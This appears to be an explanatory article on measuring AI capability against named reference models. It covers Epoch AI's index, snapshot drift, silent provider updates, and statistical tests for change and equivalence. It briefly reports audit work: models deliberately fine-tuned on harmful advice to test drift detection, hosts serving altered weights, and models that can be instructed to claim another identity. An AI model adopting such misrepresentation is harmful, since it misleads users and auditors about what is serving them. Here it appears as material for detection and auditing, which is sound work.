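# Named AI models as reference points for measuring capability

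## What it means to measure one model by another

People who follow artificial intelligence often describe a system's capability by naming another system. They call a new model "GPT-4 level", or an advance "as big as GPT-3 to GPT-4". The named model is a *reference model*, a fixed point against which the speaker measures something else. Most of the familiar ones come from two American companies. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024.

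People measure one model by another in several ways. A *level claim* is a statement that a model matches a reference model, for instance that GPT-4o mini, a small model OpenAI released in July 2024, is at GPT-4 level. A *generation jump* is the difference between two successive named models, and people use it as a unit, as when someone calls an advance half as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (though observers dispute how large that one was). The most formal method is an index pinned to named models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch chose the scores of these two *anchor models* and estimates every other model's score relative to them from its test results.

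Each of these claims depends on the reference model staying the same. A 2023 claim that a model is "GPT-4 level" means the same thing in 2026 only if "GPT-4" still refers to the same model.

### Benchmarks, and scores built from many of them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, for example, consists of school-level arithmetic word problems, and a model's score is the share it gets right. In a table that Epoch AI published with an early edition of its index, GPT-4 scores 92% on GSM8K, while GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B both score 91%, even though the index places Qwen2.5-Coder-32B six points below GPT-4o mini. These scores are too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish the models, a problem called saturation. The opposite problem occurs when a benchmark is so hard that weak and middling models alike score near zero. OTIS Mock AIME,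 a set of competition mathematics problems, went from too hard to saturated in under two and a half years. GPT-4 solved 1% of the problems, and GPT-5, at its high setting, solved 91%.

Many recent models write out their working before they answer, and the user can choose how much by setting the *reasoning effort*. GPT-5 mini solved 78% of OTIS Mock AIME at medium effort and 87% at high effort, and its index score rose from 141.96 to 144.11. So a model's name identifies a single score only if the effort is also given.

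Since no single benchmark covers the whole range from GPT-3 to the present, Epoch AI estimates one capability score from many. Its statistical model is short:

$$\text{performance}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,[C_m-D_b]\big)$$

Here C is the capability of model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, α is the slope of that benchmark (how sharply scores rise with capability), and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score one half. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the observed scores. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, because overlaps in which models were tested on which benchmarks connect the results. The early edition used 1,123 results from 147 models and 39 benchmarks, at most a fifth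 of the possible pairings.

An estimate of this kind needs an uncertainty interval, a range that shows how far the number might have moved with somewhat different data. Epoch AI uses a bootstrap to calculate 90% intervals for the benchmark scores that its curves predict. It draws a new data set at random from the observed scores, fits the model again, repeats this many times, and reports the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results. In the early edition, GPT-4o mini scores 126.07 and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 125.69, a lead of 0.38 points for the small model. But the same table puts GPT-5 at high effort 0.37 points below GPT-5 at medium effort, although high effort did better on both of the benchmarks that the table lists for the two settings. A gap of that size is poor evidence for a ranking, so this index supports describing GPT-4o mini as "at GPT-4 level"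 but not as "better than GPT-4".

### Why people reach for names

One reason to compare a model with a named model is that benchmarks don't stay useful for long. Epoch AI estimates that they saturate in one to three years, so a statement like "it scores 92% on GSM8K" soon becomes uninformative, while "it matches GPT-4" can still be useful after the test behind it is saturated. Another reason is that readers who have used GPT-4 for months have some idea of what it could write and where it failed, but a score like 125.69 doesn't give them that.

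General ability at intellectual tasks has no natural unit comparable to metres per second, which measure a runner's speed regardless of who else is running. The nearest candidate is probably time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures models by the length of task they can complete, in hours of skilled human work. When Epoch AI launched its capability index, it observed that five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of that length. Hours are a real unit, but they measure the task rather than the model, and the result depends on which tasks METR includes.

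### Origin and unit

Expressing a temperature in degrees requires a choice of origin and unit. Suppose the mercury in an unmarked glass tube stands 60 millimetres high in melting ice, 260 in boiling water, and 110 in a certain room. The room is then a quarter of the way from ice to boiling water, since 50 is a quarter of 200. To give its temperature in degrees, someone must also assign numbers to ice and boiling water.
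Choosing 0 and 100 puts the room at 25 degrees, while choosing 32 and 212 puts it at 77. These choices fix the scale's origin, which is where zero falls, and its unit, which is the size of a degree. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in both but describe the same temperatures.

Capability scores have no fixed zero or unit. Suppose a model has capability 150, and a benchmark has difficulty 140 and slope 0.1. The formula predicts σ(0.1 × 10) = σ(1), or 73%. Subtracting 100 from every capability and difficulty gives σ(0.1 × [50 − 40]), which is still 73%. Multiplying all capabilities and difficulties by ten and dividing all slopes by ten also gives 73%. Benchmark results can't favour one of these versions over another, because they all predict the same results.

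Psychometricians, who measure human abilities with tests, have faced this problem for decades. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (Choi, 2026) makes the general point that something outside the data has to supply both the origin and the unit. The usual convention sets the average of the tested group at 0 and its standard deviation at 1, so what a score of 0 means depends on who was in the group. The zero of an AI index built this way would shift whenever someone added a batch of stronger models. Two named anchors prevent that shift, which is a good reason to use them.

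Percentages of a score, and claims such as "twice as capable", are meaningless because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. GPT-5's 150 is 19% more than GPT-4's 125.69, but subtracting 100 from every score, which changes nothing of substance, makes it 95% more. Ratios between differences in score stay the same wherever the zero is and however large the points are. The difference between o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and GPT-5 (both at medium effort) is 5.86 points, which is 24% of the 24.31 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The generation jump can therefore serve as a unit on such a scale.

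Choi shows that the data are equally compatible with any transformation of the scale that keeps the scores in the same order, including one that stretches the top more than the bottom, provided that the analyst changes the shape of the curve to match. Epoch AI describes a ten-point gain as equally impressive "in theory" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. That equality depends on the choice of a logistic curve, which rules out such stretching, and benchmark scores alone cannot confirm it.

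### The VAX and its successors

Computer engineers also measured hardware against a named reference machine. In October 1977 Digital Equipment Corporation introduced the VAX-11/780, a popular minicomputer. Manufacturers at the time rated machines in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, and the industry used the VAX as its 1 MIPS reference, according to Texas Instruments' *Dhrystone*. The rating was nominal. In *A Characterization of Processor Performance in the VAX-11/780*, Emer and Clark attached a monitor to the processor and found that an average instruction took 10.6 cycles of 200 nanoseconds each, so the machine actually ran about 0.47 million instructions per second.

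This did little harm, because "10 VAX MIPS" meant ten times as fast as a VAX. The real problem, Slater objected in an editorial, was that the rating left open the question "on what program?" MIPS Computer Systems, a processor maker, reported that its M/1000 ran two popular small benchmarks 13 to 14 times as fast as a VAX, but rated the machine at 10. The multiple depended on the test even though the reference machine was fixed. Claims that one model is at another's level have the same weakness. GPT-4o mini scores one point below GPT-4 on GSM8K but six points above it on OTIS Mock AIME.

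The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit founded in 1988, answered Slater's question by fixing the programs as well as the reference machine. It kept the VAX as the reference, so every SPEC metric for that machine was one by definition, according to Dixit's *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks*. A tester divides the reference machine's time on each program by the new machine's time, then takes the geometric mean of the ratios (for two numbers, the square root of their product).

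When machines are scored by their speed relative to a reference machine, the choice of mean can change which one wins. Suppose machine A runs two programs in 10 seconds each, and machine B takes 5 seconds and 20. Against a reference machine that needs 10 seconds for each, A's ratios are 1 and 1 and B's are 2 and 0.5. Against a reference that needs 10 and 40, A gets 1 and 4 and B gets 2 and 2. With ordinary averages, B wins the first comparison, 1.25 to 1, and A wins the second, 2.5 to 2, so the winner depends on the reference. The geometric mean gives a tie both times. SPEC explains in its current documentation that, with the geometric mean, the relative performance of any two systems stays the same whatever the reference machine.

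SPEC could therefore replace the reference without loss, and has. SPEC (2017) lists the 2017 suite's reference, a Sun Fire V490 server, at exactly 1.00. The 2026 suite uses a Lenovo ThinkSystem HR330A, which ended what ServeTheHome, a hardware review site, describes as a long run of reference machines with SPARC processors. But SPEC (2026) also changed the programs, which now number 52 instead of 43. SPEC offers no formula for converting a 2017 result into a 2026 one, because machines that do well on the old programs tend to do well on the new ones, but not always. SPEC could not have kept the old programs forever, because timed programs are subject to another form of saturation. According to Dixit, SPEC first replaced its programs in 1992 because machines had become so fast that they finished some of the 1989 programs too quickly to time reliably.

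### When the reference is a hosted service

People can keep a reference machine and run new programs on it years later. The 2017 suite's reference machine, the V490, had been on sale since February 2007 when Oracle ran the new programs on it in November 2016. A machine's published times can also be used without the machine itself. In *How Many VAXes Fit in the Palms of Your Hands?*, Henning (2021) repaired the source code of the long-retired 1989 suite until it would run on a modern system, then used the VAX's published times to estimate that one core of a 2021 Intel processor was 17,826 times as fast as a VAX.

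GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 run on computers that their owners control. Outsiders can send text and get text back, but they can't keep a copy of the model. The owner may change what a name refers to, or stop offering the model. Models with openly published weights, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, are closer to the VAX, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep running it. Benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, so somebody also has to run the reference model on new tests, and by then its owner may well have lost interest in it.

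The fixed point can therefore move in three ways, the first of which is an update to the model. Providers usually issue dated snapshots of a model, which don't change, and a general name, or alias, which they can point to a newer snapshot at any time. The early edition from Epoch AI puts the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 at 125.69 and the June 2023 snapshot at 122.18. Some of that gap may be estimation error. Still, a unit defined as "GPT-4 to GPT-5" is 24.31 points when measured from the March snapshot and 27.82 points, or 14% more, when measured from the June one.

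A model is *retired* when its provider withdraws it. Its old scores remain valid for the tests it was run on, but outsiders can no longer run new ones. Comparisons with later models must then rely on other models that were run on both the old and new tests, and each of these links adds error.

A reference model's measured score can change even when the model itself has not. An evaluator may get a different result after changing the prompt or correcting the questions, and an index's maintainers may re-estimate every score after adding data. Epoch AI warns that scores may shift slightly even for models whose own data have not changed, and that it may revisit the anchors themselves. As long as the anchors stay the same, their published scores are fixed by choice at 130 and 150, so a change in the estimate for GPT-5, one of the anchors, appears as a change in other models' scores. Similarly,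 a thermometer marked 100 at the boiling point on a mountain where water boils at 95 °C will still read 100 in boiling water there, but it will read 60 in a room that is really at 57 °C.

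## Identifying the reference model and checking that it has not changed

### One name, several systems

OpenAI released a series of systems named GPT-4 between March 2023 and April 2024, adding "Turbo" to the names of the later ones. Anthropic released a second model named Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, four months after the first. Epoch AI scores each version separately in its data of 1 September 2026.

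| Version | ECI score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 121.9 | 116.0–124.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 126.0 | 120.9–127.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | none (anchor) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 134.3 | 129.9–138.7 |

The four GPT-4 scores span 5.7 points. Dividing this span by the rate at which the best models' scores on the index have risen converts it to time. Epoch AI estimates that rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering. The span therefore equals about 5 months of progress at the newer rate (5.7 ÷ 14 × 12) and about 11 months at the older one, which applied when these snapshots were current.

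The choice of snapshot can also change the answer to a historical question, such as when open-weight models caught up with GPT-4. In Epoch AI's table, the first open-weight model to score above the June 2023 snapshot was Llama 3-70B, which Meta released on 18 April 2024. The first to score above the April 2024 Turbo snapshot was Llama 3.1-405B, released on 23 July.

All four GPT-4 intervals overlap, but that doesn't settle whether the versions differ. Epoch AI computes every score from the same 500 resampled data sets, so an error that raises one score may raise its neighbours too. A better check is to compare two versions within each of the 500 fits and count how often each scores higher. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the June version is an anchor fixed at 130 and has no interval, so the uncertainty about the gap is all in the October version's interval, which only just includes 130.

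Some names cover a narrower range of scores, such as GPT-4o, whose three snapshots are within 0.6 points of each other. A newer snapshot does not always score higher than an older one. The Gemini 2.5 Pro snapshots from March, May and June 2025 score 144.6, 143.0 and 145.8. Even a label that includes a month can be ambiguous. Epoch AI lists "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)" with a release date of 25 January 2024, and confirming which snapshot that is would require the full identifier that a program sends to OpenAI.

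### What to record

According to its documentation, Epoch AI always treats versions released on different days as separate models. For each version, it combines results across reasoning efforts and hosting companies and keeps the highest score on each benchmark, because it wants to capture the upper end of what the model can do. The anchor "GPT-5", which an early edition tied to medium effort, now refers to GPT-5 at whichever effort did best. Someone who runs the model at low effort shouldn't expect the performance that its index score implies. The rule also favours models that people have tested often. For example, if two settings both have a true score of 82%, and each measurement has a standard error of 1.2 points, the higher of the two results will average 82.7%.

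A tester who wants to reuse a reference model should record the snapshot's full identifier, the reasoning effort, the tools and surrounding software, the exact prompt, the hosting provider and the date of the test. An entry might read "gpt-4-0613, no reasoning setting, no tools, prompt attached, OpenAI's API, 3 May 2024".

A tool's reasoning effort and prompt can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains why users of its coding tool had found it getting worse in the spring of 2026. On 4 March the company lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium, and on 7 April it restored the old default. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for more than an hour. On 16 April the company added an instruction to keep replies short, and one evaluation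 showed a 3% drop with this instruction for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. None of this affected programs that called the models directly through the API (the interface that lets software send text to a model). Two people who tested "Opus 4.6" on the same day in March, one through the tool and one through the API, could therefore have tested it under different conditions.

The surrounding software can affect a score more than the model does. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) ran GPT-4 inside a program that searches Wikipedia to answer questions. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% with the March 2023 snapshot to 37.8% with the June snapshot. In the paper's example, the March snapshot had found the right answer, but the program couldn't parse the format of its reply.

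### Aliases, snapshots and silent updates

An alias such as "gpt-5" suits customers who always want the current version, but it cannot serve as a fixed reference point because the model behind it can change. According to Google's documentation, its auto-updated alias always points to the latest stable Gemini model. DeepSeek has used the name deepseek-chat for several successive versions since May 2024. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a test in which Kirgis and colleagues examined ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart. By the second examination, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

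*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined how well nine model providers let customers avoid silent updates. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned identifiers. Five explain in their product documentation how to pin a snapshot, and two publish a central list of which snapshot each alias currently points to. One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence behind it.

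The form of a model's name doesn't show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall give claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias, but *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) cites Anthropic's documentation as showing that the undated identifiers of the Claude 4.6 generation are fixed snapshots and that no dated form exists. A tester has to check each provider's documentation and keep a copy of the relevant page, since the provider can edit it.

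A pinned snapshot fixes the weights, the numbers that training produced, but the model's behaviour also depends on safety filters, system prompts, routing rules and the software that runs it. Abraham and Bucknall use the term *silent update* for any change to the system that materially affects its behaviour and that the provider doesn't disclose. They found no provider that lets an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one its published evaluations describe. Six of the nine providers they studied also have terms of service that restrict benchmarking, or that forbid competitive uses in ways that may discourage it. Outsiders can still test the model's behaviour, but only while the provider keeps the snapshot available.

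### How to test for a change

The procedure needs preparation, because nobody can go back and question last year's system.

1. Choose a set of questions with definite answers, run it on the snapshot, and save every reply together with the settings.
2. Run the same set again at once. The differences between these two runs show how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.
3. Run it again months later with identical settings.
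4. Test whether the new result differs from the old by more than chance would explain.

Kaplan calls the second step a null test and compares it to weighing the same object twice before trusting a scale. Chen and colleagues did something similar with an opinion survey. Between March and June 2023, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed. Two runs of the same snapshot disagreed on 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June, so chance variation explains only a small part of the change.

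The number of questions depends on the size of the change that matters. Suppose a model scored 85% and the tester wants to notice a fall to 82%. For two independent samples, the number of questions needed in each run is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means a false alarm in one of twenty comparisons of an unchanged model. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, a four-in-five chance of noticing a real fall of this size. The bracket comes to 0.1275 + 0.1476 = 0.2751, so n = 7.84 × 0.2751 ÷ 0.0009, or about 2,400 questions per run. With 500 questions, the same test would reliably notice only a fall to about 78%.

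A three-point fall in score is large enough to matter for claims about how many months one model lags behind another. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the value used in an earlier example, a fall from 85% to 82% corresponds to 2.2 points of capability. That is nearly two months of progress at 14 points a year, or over four months at 6 points a year.

Asking the same questions both times reduces the number needed, because an easy question tends to stay easy. Kaplan cites work which found that such paired comparisons can be several times more powerful. The tester counts the questions whose result changed between runs. If 6% of all questions go from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, the net fall is the same three points, and McNemar's test, which compares the two kinds of change, would need about 780 questions to detect it. The reduction shrinks as changes become more common, and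 disappears if the two runs agree no more often than unrelated runs would.

Running 240 questions ten times each averages out the randomness in the model's answers, which helps to show whether performance on those questions has changed. It doesn't show how the model performs on other questions, so it is not a substitute for running 2,400 different ones. Kaplan asked each question in six paraphrases and, for the same reason, treated the question rather than the paraphrase as the independent unit.

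A report of "no significant change" should also state how large a change the test could have missed. If both runs of 2,400 questions come out at 85%, the 95% interval for the difference is two points either way (treating the runs as independent), so a fall of nearly two points could have gone unnoticed. Monthly tests at 5% significance will raise at least one false alarm in about 46% of years even if the model never changes, assuming independent results. The simplest remedy is to confirm an alarm with a second run before announcing a change.

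A model's average score can hide changes in its behaviour. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy on a US medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4% between the March and June snapshots, while 12.2% of its answers changed. Kaplan deliberately changed two small open-weight models by training them on harmful medical advice. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't move, though two of the seven had clearly shifted. One of the models could reason before answering. With reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice in its training data rose, but with reasoning on, it behaved normally until that share passed three quarters. This is a good reason to repeat the check at more than one reasoning effort.

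### GPT-4 in the spring of 2023

In the best-known study of this kind, Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4's March and June 2023 snapshots. They gave each snapshot 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked it to think step by step and say whether each number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The March GPT-4 snapshot wrote out its reasoning, averaging 638 characters per reply. The June snapshot did not follow the instruction to think step by step and replied in about four characters. It called almost 99% of the numbers composite, which is correct about half the time on this set.

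On 50 easy programming problems, the share of replies that ran and passed the tests as delivered fell from 52% for the March snapshot to 10% for the June one. The June snapshot added formatting marks around its code, which made the file invalid. With the marks removed, the success rate was 52% for March and 70% for June. The June snapshot was therefore worse for users who wanted code to paste into a program, but better for those who wanted code to read.

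Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected when many people took the first version of the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an article in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguished capability, which a model acquires in its long and expensive initial training, from behaviour, which later and cheaper fine-tuning can alter a great deal. The first version had tested whether GPT-4 could identify primes, but had used only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March snapshot nearly always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot nearly always guessed "composite". In their view, neither snapshot could tell primes from composites, and only the usual guess had changed.

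The 84.0% comes from the revised version, which has equal numbers of primes and composites, so giving the same answer every time can't explain it. The results probably disagree because the two teams chose their composites differently. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even and so easy for a model to rule out as primes. Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30. The March snapshot may have correctly worked through the easy composites step by step and guessed at the hard ones, though neither team tested this.

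In October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) still held that there was no evidence of lost capability, but that users needed slightly different prompts to bring it out. That seems right about the evidence, although nobody showed the June snapshot reaching 84% under another prompt. Even if capability was unchanged, the change in behaviour matters for a reference model, because a benchmark records behaviour under a particular prompt. An evaluator who kept the same prompt but let "GPT-4" change from the March snapshot to the June one would have compared every later model with a different standard. The June snapshot also scores 4.3 points lower on Epoch AI's index, which draws on many benchmarks.

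### Drift under a fixed identifier

Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots that OpenAI had labelled as different. More recent studies report changes under a single identifier. In the largest, *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models decide whether to invest in a startup, and how much, while varying only the founder's name and university. He made 248,400 calls in three rounds over 13 months. Of the four models he tested in September 2025, only a GPT-4.1 snapshot dated 14 April 2025 was still available under the same identifier a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but only about four fifths as much as before, and its overall pattern of bias differed significantly.

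Facchini calls this *version drift*, a change in how the provider delivers nominally the same model. In *product drift*, by contrast, the name comes to refer to a different model. The result suggests that a dated identifier doesn't guarantee constant behaviour. It doesn't show that GPT-4.1 became more or less capable, because Facchini measured bias in one model and couldn't identify the cause of the change.

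*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* reports that a Claude model's behaviour changed under an identifier that Anthropic documents as fixed. The model used step-by-step thinking in 59% of runs in June 2026 and in 100% later. One component of the measured bias halved, while a related one stayed the same. The likely cause is a change in the policy for when the model thinks, not in its weights. No API setting gives access to that policy, so the paper advises researchers to record dates and a few benchmark behaviours along with the model's identifier.

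A third report is much weaker. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) measured how strongly an evaluating model influenced an AI agent. With the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o as the evaluator, the measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. But a broken program, such as one that could no longer read the model's replies, would also produce eight exact zeros, and eight runs of one set-up are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

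### The same weights on different hosts

The largest open-weight models need more computing power than most people have, so users pay a company to run them. This can cause similar problems, because the company may store the weights at lower numerical precision to save money (*quantization*) or make a mistake in the software.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) devised a text-only test of whether a host is serving the published model. They took 25 short passages from Wikipedia and collected ten continuations of each from the host and ten from a copy of the published weights. They then counted how many tokens (words or pieces of words) matched, position by position, between pairs of continuations. If the two sources are the same model, mixed pairs, with one continuation from each source, should match about as often as pairs from the same source. For example, if pairs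 within each source share 12 tokens on average and mixed pairs share 9, the test statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6, whereas identical sources would give about 0. To judge whether 6 is too large to be chance, the tester can shuffle the continuations between the two groups many times and recompute the statistic each time.

In simulations, the test detected changes such as quantization with a median power of 77%. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Gao and colleagues applied it in the summer of 2024 to 31 combinations of host and Llama model, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Some differed from the original more than a different model would have. Those hosts may have changed their systems since, so the count may be out of date. A claim that a model "matches Llama 3.1-405B" should therefore name the host or be based on a test of the tester's own copy of the weights.

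Cruder checks are unreliable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers to distinguish the output of four models from that of their quantized copies. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Asking models about their size or precision produced reliable answers in fewer than 5% of cases, and instructing a model to claim another identity often worked.

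Several newer tests are more sensitive but need more access. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares a host's replies with those from a local copy of the model, to catch substitutions such as a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 2 9B. According to *DiFR* (2025), the tester takes one reply from the host and typically 100 from the local copy, then ranks the host's reply among them by the probability that the local copy assigns to each. Over many prompts, an honest host's ranks should be spread evenly. The test requires the model's weights, so testers can't use it on GPT-4 or Claude.

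*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect changes in a model without access to its weights. The method repeatedly requests a single token and tracks the probabilities that the API reports for it. It detected a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods, but it works only where the provider reveals those probabilities. According to Cai and colleagues, in March 2025 OpenAI returned them for the 20 most likely tokens and Anthropic returned none. For services that resell access to other companies' models, *KBF* (2026) offers a test that fingerprints a model by the limits of its knowledge. The test detected all 155 substitutions tried across 16 services and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models.

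All of these tests detect whether a system has changed, but they don't measure whether it has become better or worse. A single fine-tuning step may be detectable and have no effect on any benchmark. It makes sense to run a cheap identity test often and repeat the 2,400 questions when it detects a change. A closed model has to be compared with its own past outputs, so the tester must save replies or probabilities on the day the model becomes a reference.

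### Degraded service that a provider has confirmed

Outsiders who detect a change can rarely find out why it happened, but Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains a case in which the company traced the faults itself. On 5 August 2025 its system began to send 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts, which lowered the quality of the replies. A routine change on 29 August increased the share of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Two further bugs, introduced on 25 August, corrupted some replies, for instance by putting Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic attributed all the problems to the three bugs and stated that it never reduces quality to cope with demand.

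Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI. Its effect also varied between users, because a user whose request had gone to the wrong servers was likely to be sent there again. An evaluator running a benchmark on 31 August could therefore have had nearly all the questions answered by faulty servers, or none of them.

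Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. The effect on average scores may also have been too small to detect. If 16% of requests are misrouted and their success rate is 10 percentage points lower, the average falls by 1.6 points, which is too little for a comparison of two runs of 2,400 questions to detect reliably. Anthropic has since promised more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on the systems that serve customers.

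Users can partly protect themselves by noting the date and the host. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the investigation was under way by 12 September and closed on 17 September, and it links to the dates of each fault. An evaluator who tested Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's API in the last days of August can look up that entry and rerun the test.

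## Judging whether a model is at "GPT-4 level"

### Four criteria, one model

Even when everyone agrees which snapshot "GPT-4" refers to, saying that another model is at its level requires a criterion. People use at least four: an equal score on one benchmark, equal or better scores on most of a set of benchmarks, an equal rating in human preference votes, and an equal score on a composite index. These can give different results for the same model, as they do for Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model that Anthropic released in March 2024. The figures come from Epoch AI's data on prices and, in the last row, from its index of September 2026.

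| Test | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programming problems) | 67% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 33% | 33% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 86% | 71% |
| Chatbot Arena (human votes) | 1,186 | 1,179 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 126.2 | 117.5 |

Judging by a single benchmark, the answer from this table depends on which benchmark is chosen. The tie on GPQA Diamond means little, because guessing on its four-option questions would score 25%, so the test was mostly too hard for both models. On HumanEval, a June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the generation before GPT-4, scores 71% in the same data. That is higher than GPT-4's score, perhaps because testers used different set-ups, so matching GPT-4 on HumanEval alone can't be what people mean by GPT-4 level.

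Haiku also passes the "most of a set" criterion, since it equals or beats GPT-4 on two of the three benchmarks. But this criterion ignores the size of each difference, so a 15-point loss on MMLU counts no more than a tie on GPQA Diamond. Whoever picks the set can also influence the result. For example, a developer whose model is good at programming can add a second programming test and gain another win.

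On Chatbot Arena, users see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Haiku's rating was seven points below GPT-4's, which means it should win about 49% of votes between the two, so voters could hardly tell them apart. Votes only reflect differences that voters notice. If most of their requests are easy enough for both models, a gap on hard problems will rarely show up, and a pleasant style may count for more than a correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a very small Google model, was rated 25 points above GPT-4 but scored 75% on MMLU.

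The index puts Haiku 8.7 points below GPT-4. This is probably the best single answer of the five because it draws on the most evidence, but it compresses many abilities into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the index's method, compares predicted benchmark scores with actual ones. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Two models with the same index score may therefore suit different users. The method also leaves out speed and price, and its benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the answers would be the same.

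An index score is also a poor guide to which jobs a model can do. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on Epoch's index.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Developers and reviewers often support a level claim by pointing out that a test found no significant difference between two models. Suppose GPT-4 answers 172 of 200 questions correctly and a new model answers 160, or 86% against 80%. Treating the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

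$$\sqrt{\frac{0.86\times0.14}{200}+\frac{0.80\times0.20}{200}}=0.037$$

The gap of 6 percentage points is 1.6 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 1 point better, so the test was too small to show whether the models are equal. Treating a non-significant difference as evidence of equality also rewards small tests, because the fewer questions a developer asks, the easier it is to find no significant difference from GPT-4.

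Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is a poor substitute. Suppose two models score 120 and 126 on an index, each with a standard error of 2 points. Their 90% intervals, 116.7–123.3 and 122.7–129.3, overlap. But the errors partly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, so the standard error of the difference is 2.8 rather than 4. The 90% interval for the gap runs from 1.3 to 10.7 points, which excludes zero. The second model is very likely better in spite of the overlap. (This assumes independent errors, which the scores on Epoch AI's index don't have, as explained earlier.)

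Overlap also favours models that have been measured imprecisely. In Epoch AI's September table, Google's PaLM 2-L scores 114.7, with an interval from 106.0 to 127.1 that overlaps those of both the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4. By this test, Google matched GPT-4 within nine weeks of GPT-4's release, with a model that scores 11.5 points lower. Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B scores more than three points higher than PaLM 2-L, but it was measured more precisely, and its narrower interval falls 0.04 points short of the March snapshot's.

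### Fixing a margin in advance

A claim of equality needs a test that a model can fail by being measured too loosely. Statisticians do this with an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference that the person making the claim would still regard as unimportant. The claimant chooses the margin δ before seeing any results, then calculates a 90% interval for the difference between the two models. If L and U are the ends of this interval, the claim of equality passes only if

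$$-\delta<L\quad\text{and}\quad U<\delta$$

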